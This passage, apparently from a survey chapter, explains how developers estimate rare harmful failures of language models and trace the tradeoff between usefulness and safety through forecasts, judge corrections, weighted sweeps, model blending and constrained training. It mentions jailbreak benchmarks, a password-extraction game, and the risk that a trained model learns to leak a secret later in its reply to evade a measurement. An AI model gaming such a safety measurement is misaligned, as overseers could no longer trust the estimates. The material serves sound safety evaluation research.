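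$$\ln S(\tau) \approx a\tau + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one request in $n$ exceeds is the one where $S = 1/n$, so the line predicts it as

$$\widehat Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Suppose that one test request in 100 has a query risk $q$ above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a query risk above 1 in 10,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 requests then multiplies $-\ln q$ by two thirds, and on a straight line each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast query risk of the worst request is therefore about 0.002 among 10,000 requests, 0.017 among 100,000, and 0.065 among a million. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 requests would, over a million requests in deployment, meet one on which it fails about one time in 15.

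They tested such forecasts on older Claude models, using generated requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text rather than of any harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

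*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the line. The first is that the scores continue along it as far as the deployment size, but many common distributions, including the bell curve, eventually bend away. The second is that the test contains the kinds of request that will produce the highest scores in deployment. If a new trick for getting around safety training accounts for one request in 100,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including it, while a deployment of a million requests will include about ten such requests.

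They also show how the forecast error divides up. If $Y$ is the highest score that actually occurs in deployment, then

$$\widehat Q - Y = T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

$T$ is sampling noise. Its distribution is the same for every model apart from a scale factor, and with ten fitted scores it tends to make the forecast too high. $C$ comes from curvature, and makes the forecast too high if the scores grow more slowly than the line and too low if they grow faster. $G$ appears when the test lacks a risky kind of request. It is never negative, so it can only make the forecast too low. The remainder is small for some tail shapes but can be as large as $T$ for others. Because $C$ and $G$ differ between models, the same procedure can overestimate one model's risk and underestimate another's, which could reverse their order on a curve.

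On real requests, the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and scored each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among only 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues probably had fewer underestimates because a single generator wrote all their requests for a given substance, so a small sample was more likely to be representative than one drawn from the more varied requests of real users.

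### Training a model to fail predictably

Better statistics can't fix $G$, because a test gives no information about kinds of request it doesn't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training they repeatedly split a large set of requests at random into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment, fit the line to the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. Their main method allows only adjustments that would lower a request's risk score. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

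They tried this first on a password game, in which a small language model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had some. Training with the new method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only lowered the risk scores, cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated grid where an agent must avoid rare traps, the new method cut the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better cut it by a factor of 15. A correction fitted to past forecasts then raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

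A model that fails predictably is not necessarily safer, since a model that failed on every request would be perfectly predictable. When the researchers stopped limiting adjustments to those that lower risk, and kept the same split throughout, the squared error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the restriction, that probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, much as it did under ordinary safety training. The model trained with the restriction was safer because the training also lowered its risk, not because its failures were more predictable.

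Lower risk may explain much of the better forecasting too. Pushing all the high scores down and closer together shrinks the forecast error even if they fit a straight line no better. In a harder version of the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum tried to remove this effect by rescaling the scores. The main method's improvement factor fell from 185 to 0.20, so by this measure the method had made the forecasts worse. They treat the rescaling as a diagnostic because other ways of rescaling would give different numbers. They also tested a gentler variant that keeps the scores near their original values and spread. Its factor was 4.4, or 3.5 after rescaling, so most of its gain came from changing the shape of the tail. It lowered the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 for the main method.

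Training against a measurement can also make the measurement unreliable. The risk score in the password game covers only the first piece of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. To test for this, the researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The untrained model leaked the password in 388, including 170 where the leak came after the first piece, and the trained model leaked it in none. The training can also make models less useful. In early runs on the WildChat prompts, both this training and ordinary safety training ruined the models' replies because the penalty on changes applied at the wrong place in the reply. Models trained with the gentler variant, with the penalty moved, still answered normally. All these tests used models of at most 8 billion parameters and new requests of the same kinds as in training. It is unknown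 whether the forecasts would stay accurate for a kind of attack that the training never included, which is the most important question for deployment.

### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

All these methods rely on a judge, and with more computation they converge on the rate at which the judge flags answers. That rate differs from the failure rate. Let $r$ be the judge's recall, the share of real failures that it flags, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. Then

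$$p_{\text{flagged}} = r\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{flagged}} - f}{r - f}$$

The second formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that judge errors inflate low rates and deflate high ones. For rare failures, false positives cause almost all of this error. The image-sharing company Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the flags false.

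At a true rate of one in a million, the same judge would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. The correction could in principle subtract them, but only if the developer knew $f$ very precisely. People would have to check about a billion safe answers to bring its standard error down to one in a million. An estimator that needs 20 times fewer samples from the model doesn't reduce the number of answers people have to check.

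Checking only the flagged answers takes people much less work. In a test of three million answers, this judge would flag about 3,000, which a small team could read. If the reviewers are reliable, they remove the false positives, and the only remaining errors are failures the judge missed. When the reviewers confirm no failures, the upper bound is $3/(rn)$ instead of $3/n$, so a judge that catches 80% of failures ($r = 0.8$) raises the bound by a quarter.

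Recall is hard to measure because failures are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from a judge. At one failure in a million, a random human-labelled set of a few thousand answers would almost certainly contain no failures, so the developer couldn't use it to measure how many the judge misses. The developer has to collect known failures some other way, and the judge may catch those more or less often than it catches failures in real use.

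*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that a food-ordering assistant's automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When a check flags nothing and its recall may also be zero, no correction can recover the failure rate. The check missed the defects because nobody had connected the AI judge's notes to the decision to pass or fail a conversation. In a later set of 220 conversations, those notes recorded a suspected bug in 125.

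Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with prompts crafted to get around their safeguards, and found that the AI judges scoring the answers tended to mark safe ones as unsafe. The overall unsafe rate was 11.08% for the original prompts and 18.65% for the crafted ones. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, false alarms would make up about 40% of the lower rate. Three of the larger models looked safer under attack than without it, and the judges' behaviour is one of several possible explanations.

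A correction helps only if the error rates were measured on answers like those in the main test. Dobi and colleagues warn that risky content may be harder to judge, so error rates measured on a conveniently chosen set can be wrong for the main sample. They therefore draw their human-checked sample the same way as the main sample.

### When test requests differ from real ones

An estimate also inherits whatever is wrong with the choice of requests. The 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used were all harmful, but most requests to a deployed model are not. If a share $s$ of real requests is harmful, the rare-failure probability is

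$$p = s\,p_{\text{harmful}} + (1-s)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where the other two terms are the failure probabilities on each kind of request. Suppose $s$ is 1 in 10,000. If ordinary requests never caused failures, a developer could show that $p$ is below one in a million by showing that the model fails on fewer than 1% of harmful requests. By the rule of three, that takes only about 300 answers without a failure. But if $s$ turned out to be 1 in 1,000, the same test would support only 1 in 100,000. And checking that ordinary requests contribute less than one in a million would take about three million answers again.

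Forecasts of the worst request are even more sensitive to differences between the test prompts and the requests in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of requests can look almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have very different worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. In the password game, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training method handled this mismatch, but it needed samples of the requests the model would receive in deployment.

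Each day, Dobi and colleagues sample content that people actually viewed, choosing items more often if an automated score marks them as risky, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This is importance sampling applied to inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues apply it to outputs. An AI developer could do the same with users' requests after release, and with requests to an earlier model before release. Requests to an earlier model would still differ somewhat from those the new model will receive because, as Jones and colleagues point out, people find new uses for a more capable model, and attackers adapt to whatever the new model refuses.

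## Tracing the curve with weights

The simplest way to trace a curve is to combine the two measures into one number and train for that. Researchers call this scalarization, and its most common form is a weighted sum. If $U(\pi)$ is a policy's average usefulness and $p(\pi)$ its rare-failure probability, the developer looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; U(\pi) - \lambda\, p(\pi)$$

and repeats the search for many values of the weight $\lambda$.

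### The weight as a price

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much average usefulness to give up to prevent failures. With usefulness on a 0–100 scale and $\lambda = 100{,}000$, one extra failure per 100,000 requests raises $p$ by 0.00001 and lowers the total by 1, the same as losing one point of average usefulness. At $\lambda = 100$, the same increase in failures lowers the total by only 0.001, so training would do almost nothing to prevent it.

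Three of the invented models from the background section were on the frontier. Their totals show how the choice depends on the price.

| Model | Usefulness | Failure probability | Total at λ = 1,000 | At λ = 10,000 | At λ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 in 1,000 | **89.0** | 80.0 | −10.0 |
| B | 86 | 1 in 5,000 | 85.8 | **84.0** | 66.0 |
| D | 75 | 1 in 50,000 | 75.0 | 74.8 | **73.0** |

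A is the best option when $\lambda$ is below 5,000, B from there to about 61,000, and D above that. A developer who tried ten evenly spaced weights from 100,000 to a million would get D each time.

The weights have to cover several orders of magnitude because the price that leads to a given failure probability rises as failures get rarer. If every tenfold cut in $p$ costs $c$ points of usefulness, the total is highest at

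$$p = \frac{c}{\lambda \ln 10}$$

With $c = 2$, a weight of about 87,000 gives a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, and a weight of about 870,000 gives 1 in a million.

Many papers instead multiply one score by $w$ and the other by $1-w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda = (1-w)/w$, but varying $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 only covers values of $\lambda$ from about 0.11 to 9. That range can be enough for two reward-model scores on similar scales, but it is far too narrow for a raw failure probability.

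### The sweep

The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose a set of weights, for example $\lambda$ = 0, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and so on up to 10 million.
2. Train one model for each weight, from the same starting model and with everything else unchanged.
3. Measure each model's average usefulness and failure probability on requests that played no part in training.
4. Discard the dominated models.
5. If two neighbouring models are far apart, try a weight between theirs.

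Some of the trained models are dominated and should be discarded, because real training runs fall short of the best possible policy by varying amounts. If training found the best policy for each positive weight, none of the models would be dominated, since any model that dominated the best policy would have a higher weighted total, which is impossible.

The reverse doesn't hold, since some frontier points may not win at any weight. That is one reason why Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weighting during training. Another is that some objectives stop improving early, and a fixed weight keeps spending effort on them. In one version they multiply the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint has extended the frontier. On maths problems, where the goals were accuracy,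 brevity and clarity, this improved all three averages under some weightings and training algorithms but not others. A second version changes the weights themselves, and its finished models no longer correspond to a price that anyone chose in advance. (Constrained methods also learn $\lambda$ during training, to meet a fixed limit.)

Before running a sweep, a developer can check whether the two goals conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often the preferred answer in the training data differed between two objectives. In a set of human ratings, it differed between helpfulness and correctness on only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight they tried. It differed between helpfulness and brevity on 77.4% of pairs, and changing the weight moved the model along a clear tradeoff.

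### Even weights, uneven points

Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced models, whatever the scale. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, explain this by treating the weight $w$ as a dial that moves a point along the frontier. If $f(w)$ is the pair of scores that the weight leads to, the point moves at speed $v(w) = \|df/dw\|$. By the time the dial reaches $w$, the point has covered this share of the frontier's length:

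$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 v(u)\,du}$$

One step of the dial skips a long stretch of the frontier where the speed is high, while several training runs produce nearly the same model where it is low. For a single request with a fixed list of possible answers, the speed is roughly proportional to the variance of the difference between the two rewards across the model's answers. If a model almost always gives the same answer, this variance is almost zero, so turning the dial hardly changes the model.

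To get $N+1$ evenly spaced models, a developer needs the weights at which $\Phi$ equals 0, $1/N$, $2/N$ and so on up to 1. Nobody knows $\Phi$ in advance, so Jiang and colleagues estimate it during training. They start with even weights and train each model briefly. Then they measure the distances between neighbouring models' scores, add them up to estimate $\Phi$, and choose new weights. Each model continues training from where it stopped, so the total amount of training can stay the same as in an ordinary sweep. Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in $\Phi$ shrinks to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$, under conditions which ensure that every frontier point is optimal at some weight.

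They compared the two approaches on three small decision-making tasks and one language-model task. The table gives the longest gap between neighbouring models divided by the shortest, which would be 1 if the models were evenly spaced.

| Task | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea treasure (value against time) | 17.16 | 1.45 |
| Fishing against wood-gathering | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car (speed against effort) | 74.96 | 3.75 |
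| Summaries of Reddit posts (quality against faithfulness) | 5.89 | 2.93 |

The language-model result is the weakest. It comes from a model with half a billion parameters, and the ratio of 2.93 has a standard deviation of 5.35 across ten batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. Neither score measured safety.

Anyone who applies the method to rare failures also has to choose how to measure distance. On an ordinary scale, a fall in failure probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million is a distance of only about 0.0001, so the spacing would depend almost entirely on usefulness. A stretch of the curve where failures fell a hundredfold with little loss of usefulness would get hardly any models, although it may be the most valuable part. Measuring distance on the logarithm of the failure probability would avoid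 this.

### Training on a stand-in for failure

The weighted sum contains $p$, but training can't use $p$ directly when failures are rare. Reinforcement learning works from batches of sampled answers. If the failure probability is 1 in 100,000 and each batch has 1,000 answers, only about 1 batch in 100 contains a failure. In the other 99, the penalty is zero for every answer, so $\lambda$ has no effect.

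When a failure does turn up, the update is disproportionately large. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, that one answer has a penalty of 100,000 points, while the usefulness scores around it range from 0 to 100. The penalty averages 1 point per answer, with a standard deviation of about 316. Estimating that average to within 0.1 would take about ten million answers for a single update.

Developers therefore train on a continuous cost $C$, such as the learned harm score in *Safe RLHF*:

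$$\max_{\pi}\; U(\pi) - \lambda_C\, \mathbb{E}[C]$$

Nearly every answer is now informative, because a slightly risky answer gets a larger penalty than a clearly safe one. But $\lambda_C$ is the penalty per unit of harm score, and it can't be converted into failures per 100,000 without measuring both harm scores and failure rates.

A model on the frontier for the harm score may also be dominated on real failures. Suppose two equally useful models are scored for harm from 0 to 10. The first gives mildly rude answers, which score 1, to 2% of requests, and fails seriously, which scores 10, once in a million. The second is rude to only 1% but fails seriously ten times in a million. Their mean harm scores are about 0.020 and 0.010, so the second model dominates on the harm score, even though the first fails seriously a tenth as often. A developer who applied step 4 of the sweep to the harm scores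 would discard the first model, which is the better one.

Keeping every model until you measure real failures in step 3 prevents that mistake, but it can't recover models that training on the harm score never produces. The gap between the harm score and real failures may also widen as the weight increases, because a larger weight pushes the model harder towards answers with very good safety scores, where reward models tend to be less reliable.

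Learned scores can even create an apparent tradeoff. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained on a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, in which the helpfulness ratings disagreed with those for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on a moderate 16% to 19% of pairs. Answers from the starting model that scored well on helpfulness also tended to score well on the other objective. Even so, every trained model scored worse on the second objective than the starting model. Many of the trained models had begun to give long, repetitive answers, in some cases averaging about 970 words. When the researchers blocked repetition during generation, without retraining, the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict had come from how the scoring model reacted to length and repetition.

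### Blending separately trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed tracing the whole curve with only two training runs. They train one model for each reward, starting both from the same network, and then average the parameters:

$$\theta(m) = (1-m)\,\theta_1 + m\,\theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the lists of numbers that define the two networks, and $m$ runs from 0 to 1. Each value of $m$ gives a new model, which takes seconds to compute.

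A network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, so it isn't obvious that blending weights should work. The method depends on two hypotheses: that the blended model scores at least as well on each reward as a straight line between the two originals would predict, and that the blended models are on the frontier. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified setting, as long as the two networks stay close, which fine-tuning from a shared start encourages. They also note that the true frontier is unknown, so they define it relative to one training procedure. Their frontier is therefore a recipe curve.

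In tests on news summaries with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, blending performed nearly as well as a full sweep. The area between the curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for blending and 0.340 for the sweep. On summaries of Reddit posts, blending was slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186.

Later comparisons were less favourable. In Jiang and colleagues' Reddit task, blended models covered far less of the space of good scores than a sweep of evenly spaced weights (0.75 against 3.76; larger is better), although the small model and short training may have contributed. Tsoi and Dönmez tested a more cautious version on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model at six weights, blended neighbouring pairs, and compared the blends with models trained directly at the weights in between. They also tried using the trained model with the nearest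 weight. Both shortcuts helped, but neither consistently matched direct training, and each model came from a single run.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, extended the idea by training four models: helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. They get the bad versions by swapping the labels in the preference data. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a direction of change, and likewise for harm. A developer can then add any amount of each direction to the starting model:

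$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}) + \eta_2(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

With both strengths set to 1, the result was more helpful and less harmless than a rewarded soup on all three base models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it scored 2.00 for helpfulness against the soup's 1.81, and 3.25 for harmlessness against 5.57. Each comparison uses one operating point per method, and neither point dominates, so the results don't establish which method has the better curve.

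Even steps in $m$ don't give even steps in behaviour either. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), which blends models that answer directly with models that reason at length, reports that accuracy and answer length both change slowly at low blending weights. Blending also doesn't remove the larger task of measuring rare failures. The two hypotheses concern average rewards, so a blend could in principle fail more often than either of the models it combines. Each blend therefore needs its own test, which still takes about three million judged answers at a failure rate of one in a million.

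### One model with a risk setting

Another way to avoid repeated training is to train a single model whose tradeoff can be adjusted afterwards. This approach grew out of risk-averse training, which changes the training objective. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on CVaR, the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, instead of the overall average. They sample a batch of answers, rank them by reward, and update the model using only the lowest-scoring ones.

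Training on failures alone would give the model few examples of success. So training starts from a model already fine-tuned on good text, uses whole batches at first, and gradually shrinks each batch to its worst part. Each batch also has to contain enough bad cases to learn from. With GPT-2, a small, early language model, this produced less toxic text than ordinary preference training, especially on the riskiest prompts. But each run uses one fixed $\alpha$, so tracing a curve again takes many runs.

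In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu and colleagues train one model for a whole range of risk levels. The policy $\pi(y|x,\alpha)$ receives the risk level along with the request, and training draws $\alpha$ at random:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)\big], \qquad G = r(x,y) - \tau \ln\frac{\pi(y|x,\alpha)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

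$G$ is the reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a higher CVaR is better.

Ranking answers to find the tail is awkward to analyse, so Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula with a threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\, 0)\big]\Big\}$$

If nine in ten answers have a reward of 10 and the rest have 0, the worst 20% have an average reward of 5. The formula gives the same result, since the average shortfall at the threshold $\eta = 10$ is 1, and $10 - 1/0.2 = 5$. Any other threshold gives a lower value.

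The best threshold depends on the request and the risk level, so a second, smaller network learns to predict it. During training, this network raises its prediction when less than a share $\alpha$ of answers score at or below it, and lowers it when more do. In the policy's update, all answers above the threshold count equally, while any shortfall below it is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an answer 1 point below the threshold loses 10 points.

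The researchers tried three ways to feed $\alpha$ into the model. Writing it into the prompt worked worst. Their default method uses five small sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which control how it combines information from different parts of the text. The value of $\alpha$ determines how the five sets are mixed. For their smallest model, this method added about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time.

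They trained at risk levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and prove a bound for the levels in between. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest shortfall from the best attainable CVaR at the trained levels, and $h$ the largest gap between neighbouring levels. At any risk level in the range,

$$\text{shortfall} \le \varepsilon + 2Lh$$

where $L$ limits how fast CVaR can change with the risk level. The factor of 2 arises because moving from a trained level to an untrained one can change both the best attainable value and the model's own value, each by at most $Lh$. Halving the gaps therefore halves the second term. For a fixed set of outcomes, though, the slope of CVaR is $(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)/\alpha$, which can be very steep when $\alpha$ is small. Gaps of 0.2 would be far too coarse for levels near 1 in 100,000.

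The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers and averaged the scores of the lowest-scoring share. These are the results on harmful prompts, at four risk levels that the steerable model was not trained on. Higher scores mean less harm.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
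| Risk level fixed at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk level fixed at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Separate model for each column | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Blended outputs of two neighbouring models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| One steerable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The steerable model nearly matched four separately trained ones, with differences smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.2). The pattern was the same for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and for Llama-3.1-8B, where the steerable model scored 8.68 on the worst 20% and the separate model scored 8.63. When another language model judged the Pythia-70M answers to harmful prompts, the separate models won slightly more often, in 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons.

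The setting does change behaviour. Raising it from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the score on the worst 20% of answers from 8.55 to 6.12. Gaps in the training levels mattered less than the bound might lead one to expect. Training at only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 lowered the scores in the table's last row by at most 0.05. Leaving out the top of the range lowered scores more. A model trained at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 scored 9.01 on the worst 80%, compared with 9.19.

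These results trace a curve over risk levels, not the frontier between usefulness and failures. In the table, the model with its risk level fixed at 0.1 comes within 0.06 of the steerable model in every column, so on this score alone a developer could train one cautious model and skip the adjustable risk level. A less cautious model might be more useful, but the harm experiments didn't measure usefulness. To get a frontier, a developer would have to measure average usefulness and failure probability at each setting, then discard the dominated settings as in any other sweep.

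The trained risk levels are also far above the frequency of rare failures. A level of 0.1 covers the worst tenth of answers to each prompt, and 64 samples would almost never reveal a failure with a query risk of 1 in 100,000. Lowering $\alpha$ to 1 in 100,000 would bring back the original difficulty, because only about one in 100 batches of 1,000 answers would include an answer from the tail.

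## Tracing the curve with constraints

A developer who trains with weights sets a price on failures and finds out afterwards how often the model fails. Constrained methods work the other way round. The developer sets the highest acceptable failure probability $d$, and training looks for the most useful policy within that limit:

$$V(d) = \max_{\pi}\; U(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(\pi) \le d$$

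Each limit on failure probability gives one point, so varying the limit traces the curve. Limits of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 give points evenly spaced on a log scale of failure probability, without a search for the weights that would produce them. $V(d)$ never falls as the limit loosens, because every policy that meets a tighter limit also meets a looser one.

### The multiplier is the slope of the curve

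Most constrained methods turn the problem back into a weighted sum, called the Lagrangian:

$$U(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(p(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

At the right value of the multiplier $\lambda$, the policy that maximises this sum also solves the constrained problem. If the most useful policy already meets the limit, that value is zero. Otherwise, the solution's failure probability is exactly the limit, $d$.

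In that case $\lambda$ is also the slope of the curve. Let $\pi^*$ be the solution at the limit $d$, and $\pi'$ the solution at a nearby limit $d'$. Since $\pi^*$ maximises the weighted sum,

$$V(d') = U(\pi') \le U(\pi^*) + \lambda\big(p(\pi') - p(\pi^*)\big) \le V(d) + \lambda(d' - d)$$

The curve touches a straight line of slope $\lambda$ at $d$ and never rises above it, so wherever the curve is smooth, $\lambda$ is its slope. (This assumes that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, which depends on the curve's shape.)

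In the earlier example, every tenfold cut in failures lowers usefulness by 2 points. At a limit of 1 in 100,000, the slope is about 87,000, which equals the weight that led to that point. Relaxing the limit from 10 failures per million to 11 should therefore raise usefulness by about 0.087 points, and the exact gain is 0.083. The slope is less accurate for larger changes. Tightening the limit to 1 in a million reduces usefulness by 2 points, but an estimate from the slope alone would be 0.78.

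With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ and a harm score $C$, the best policy for a given multiplier has the same form as in ordinary preference training:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda C(x,y))/\tau}$$

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call the multiplier a shadow price for harmfulness. They prove that this policy's average cost never increases as $\lambda$ rises, and that it falls at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost across answers to the same request, divided by $\tau$. A developer can therefore find the multiplier for any limit on average cost by binary search, raising it if the cost is above the limit and lowering it if the cost is below.

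Suppose a reference model answers a request harmfully one time in ten, the harmful answer has a reward 2 points higher than the safe one and a harm score of 1, and $\tau$ is 1. With no constraint, training raises the query risk from 10% to 45%. Limiting the risk to 1 in 1,000 takes a multiplier of 6.7, and limiting it to 1 in a million takes 13.6. In the previous example, the same thousandfold cut in risk would have raised the multiplier a thousandfold. Developers don't know in advance which example the real curve resembles, and they need to know this to choose weights but not to choose limits.

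### Adjusting the multiplier during training

*Safe RLHF* brought this approach to language models in 2023. Training alternates between two steps. The model first trains briefly on its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. Then the multiplier changes according to the average cost $\bar C$ of recent answers, which in its simplest form looks like this, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar C - d)\big)$$

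The penalty grows when answers are more harmful than the limit allows and shrinks when they are safer than it requires. The harm scores come from a cost model trained on human labels. People marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and the cost model learned to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below. If training settles, the average cost ends up within the limit, though individual answers may exceed it.

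Researchers disagree about whether training settles down. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that adjusting the multiplier is laborious and makes training unstable, and that the theory guarantees only that the limit holds on average over the training steps. But a developer releases the model from one step, usually the last, and averaging the parameters of all the earlier versions isn't practical for a large model.

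Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, agree about the problem and show where it comes from. When answers are too harmful the multiplier rises, and it keeps rising until they are safe enough. By then it is too high, so the model becomes overcautious until the multiplier comes down again. In the simplest mathematical version, where both sides take steps of size $a$ and a number $\sigma$ measures how strongly they affect each other, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by

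$$\sqrt{1 + a^2\sigma^2}$$

This is always greater than 1, so the model and multiplier spiral outwards. With $a = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the distance grows by only 0.5% per round, but after 1,000 rounds it is about 145 times as large.

### A fixed penalty or a better multiplier

The remedy of Pandit and colleagues is to stop adjusting the multiplier. They fix a penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost, training maximises

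$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Whether this works depends on the slope of the curve. If the curve flattens as the limit loosens, and $\lambda$ is larger than the slope at the limit, then the penalty for exceeding the limit always outweighs the gain, so the best policy meets the limit exactly. If $\lambda$ is smaller than the slope, the best policy goes past the limit until the slope has fallen to $\lambda$, just as it would with an ordinary weight. The developer no longer has to find the multiplier, but still has to choose a $\lambda$ at least as large.

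Their theorem gives a safe choice for anyone who doesn't know the slope. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ whenever

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

A policy over the limit can get at most $R_{\max}$ more reward than one within it, so the best policy never incurs a total penalty larger than $R_{\max}$. (The published theorem also allows rewards down to $-R_{\max}$, which requires doubling the penalty coefficient.) With rewards up to 10, keeping the excess below 0.001 takes a coefficient of 10,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate coefficient chosen by trying several values, so the theorem guarantees little about the models they trained. It also assumes that training finds the best policy, and it covers only the average cost.

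On 1,172 pairs of answers, people preferred the new method's answers to those of Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, written to get around safety training, the new cost model classified 14 of the new model's answers as unsafe, compared with 98 of the older model's. But the two models differ in both the penalty and the cost model, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the fixed penalty.

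The cost model may well matter more. When the researchers scored the same 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model with both cost models, the new one rated 786 as safe and the old one only 94. Human experts confirmed that 714 of the 786 were safe. The old model often penalized words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal. The same limit on average cost can therefore mean very different things under two cost models that are both meant to measure harm.

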